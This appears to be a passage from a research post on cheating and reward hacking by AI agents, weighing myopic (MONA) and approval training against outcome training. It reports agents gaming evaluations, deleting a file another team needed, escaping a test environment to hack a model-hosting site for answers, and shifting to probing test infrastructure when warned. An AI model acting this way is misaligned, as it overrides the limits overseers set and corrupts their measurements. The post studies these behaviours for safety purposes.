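Cheating is common in some current agents and rare in others. The low rates are evidence against the idea that only a short horizon can prevent cheating. Nobody has yet tried MONA on realistic tasks, so OpenAI must have reached its 0.8% rate another way. The ranking also gives no sign that cheating simply increases with ability, because several of the strongest models are among those that cheat least.

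The rates do not show whether a shorter horizon would reduce cheating further, because the models differ in far more than their training horizon and the published rate does not separate single actions from longer schemes. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The deletion took one command, so a shorter horizon would have made no difference unless an overseer had given that command a low rating.

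Other cheating takes several steps. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Breaking out was useless without the later search, so this fits the definition of a multi-step hack. The incident shows that such hacks are no longer confined to experiments built to produce them. Training may have rewarded similar schemes earlier, or the agents may have worked this one out on the spot, and myopic training addresses only the first possibility.

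A low rate can also reflect cheating that the test missed. An earlier audit by the US standards institute NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, whereas Kouremetis found it in more than a third of successful attempts. The second figure is about 100 times the first, though the two measure different things. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tries to avoid the problem by planting loopholes in ordinary computer tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This removes the unreliable judge but measures only the use of planted loopholes.

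Forbidding one way of cheating can also push models towards another. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and listed the forbidden behaviour, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. An overseer who rates steps would face the same shift and would have to recognize a trick they hadn't seen before.

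Researchers could test the effect of the horizon directly by planting loopholes in the training tasks. They could train copies of one model with the same feedback but different horizons, then count single-step and multi-step cheats separately. If the argument for MONA is right, a short horizon should reduce only the multi-step cheats. Single-step cheats matter too. InternetUA describes an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If single-step cheats can have that effect, a method that does not reduce them is less protective than its designers hoped.

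### How common hacks must be for approval to pay

According to Farquhar and colleagues, whether it is worth giving up good strategies to avoid bad ones depends on the stakes and on how likely the agent is to learn each kind. Suppose an agent can use a familiar method that actually succeeds 60% of the time or a strange one that passes the final check 80% of the time. The overseer doesn't understand the strange method and withholds approval, so an approval-trained agent uses the familiar one, while an outcome-trained agent uses the strange one.

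| The strange method is | True success, approval training | True success, outcome training |
|---|---|---|
| A real discovery | 60% | 80% |
| A hack that fools the check | 60% | 10% |

If p is the probability that a strange, high-scoring method is a hack, outcome training has an average success probability of 0.8 − 0.7p, which falls below 0.6 when p is more than about 29%. For a developer whose checks are nearly impossible to fool, the critics are right that approval wastes ability.

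Approval training compares more favorably with outcome training if a hack can do lasting damage. Suppose success is worth 1, an honest failure 0 and a hack −5. The average value of outcome training is then 0.8 − 5.8p, where p is the probability of a hack, and approval training is better once p exceeds about 3%. Developers would have to estimate p for methods they do not understand, and none of the published cheating rates measures it.
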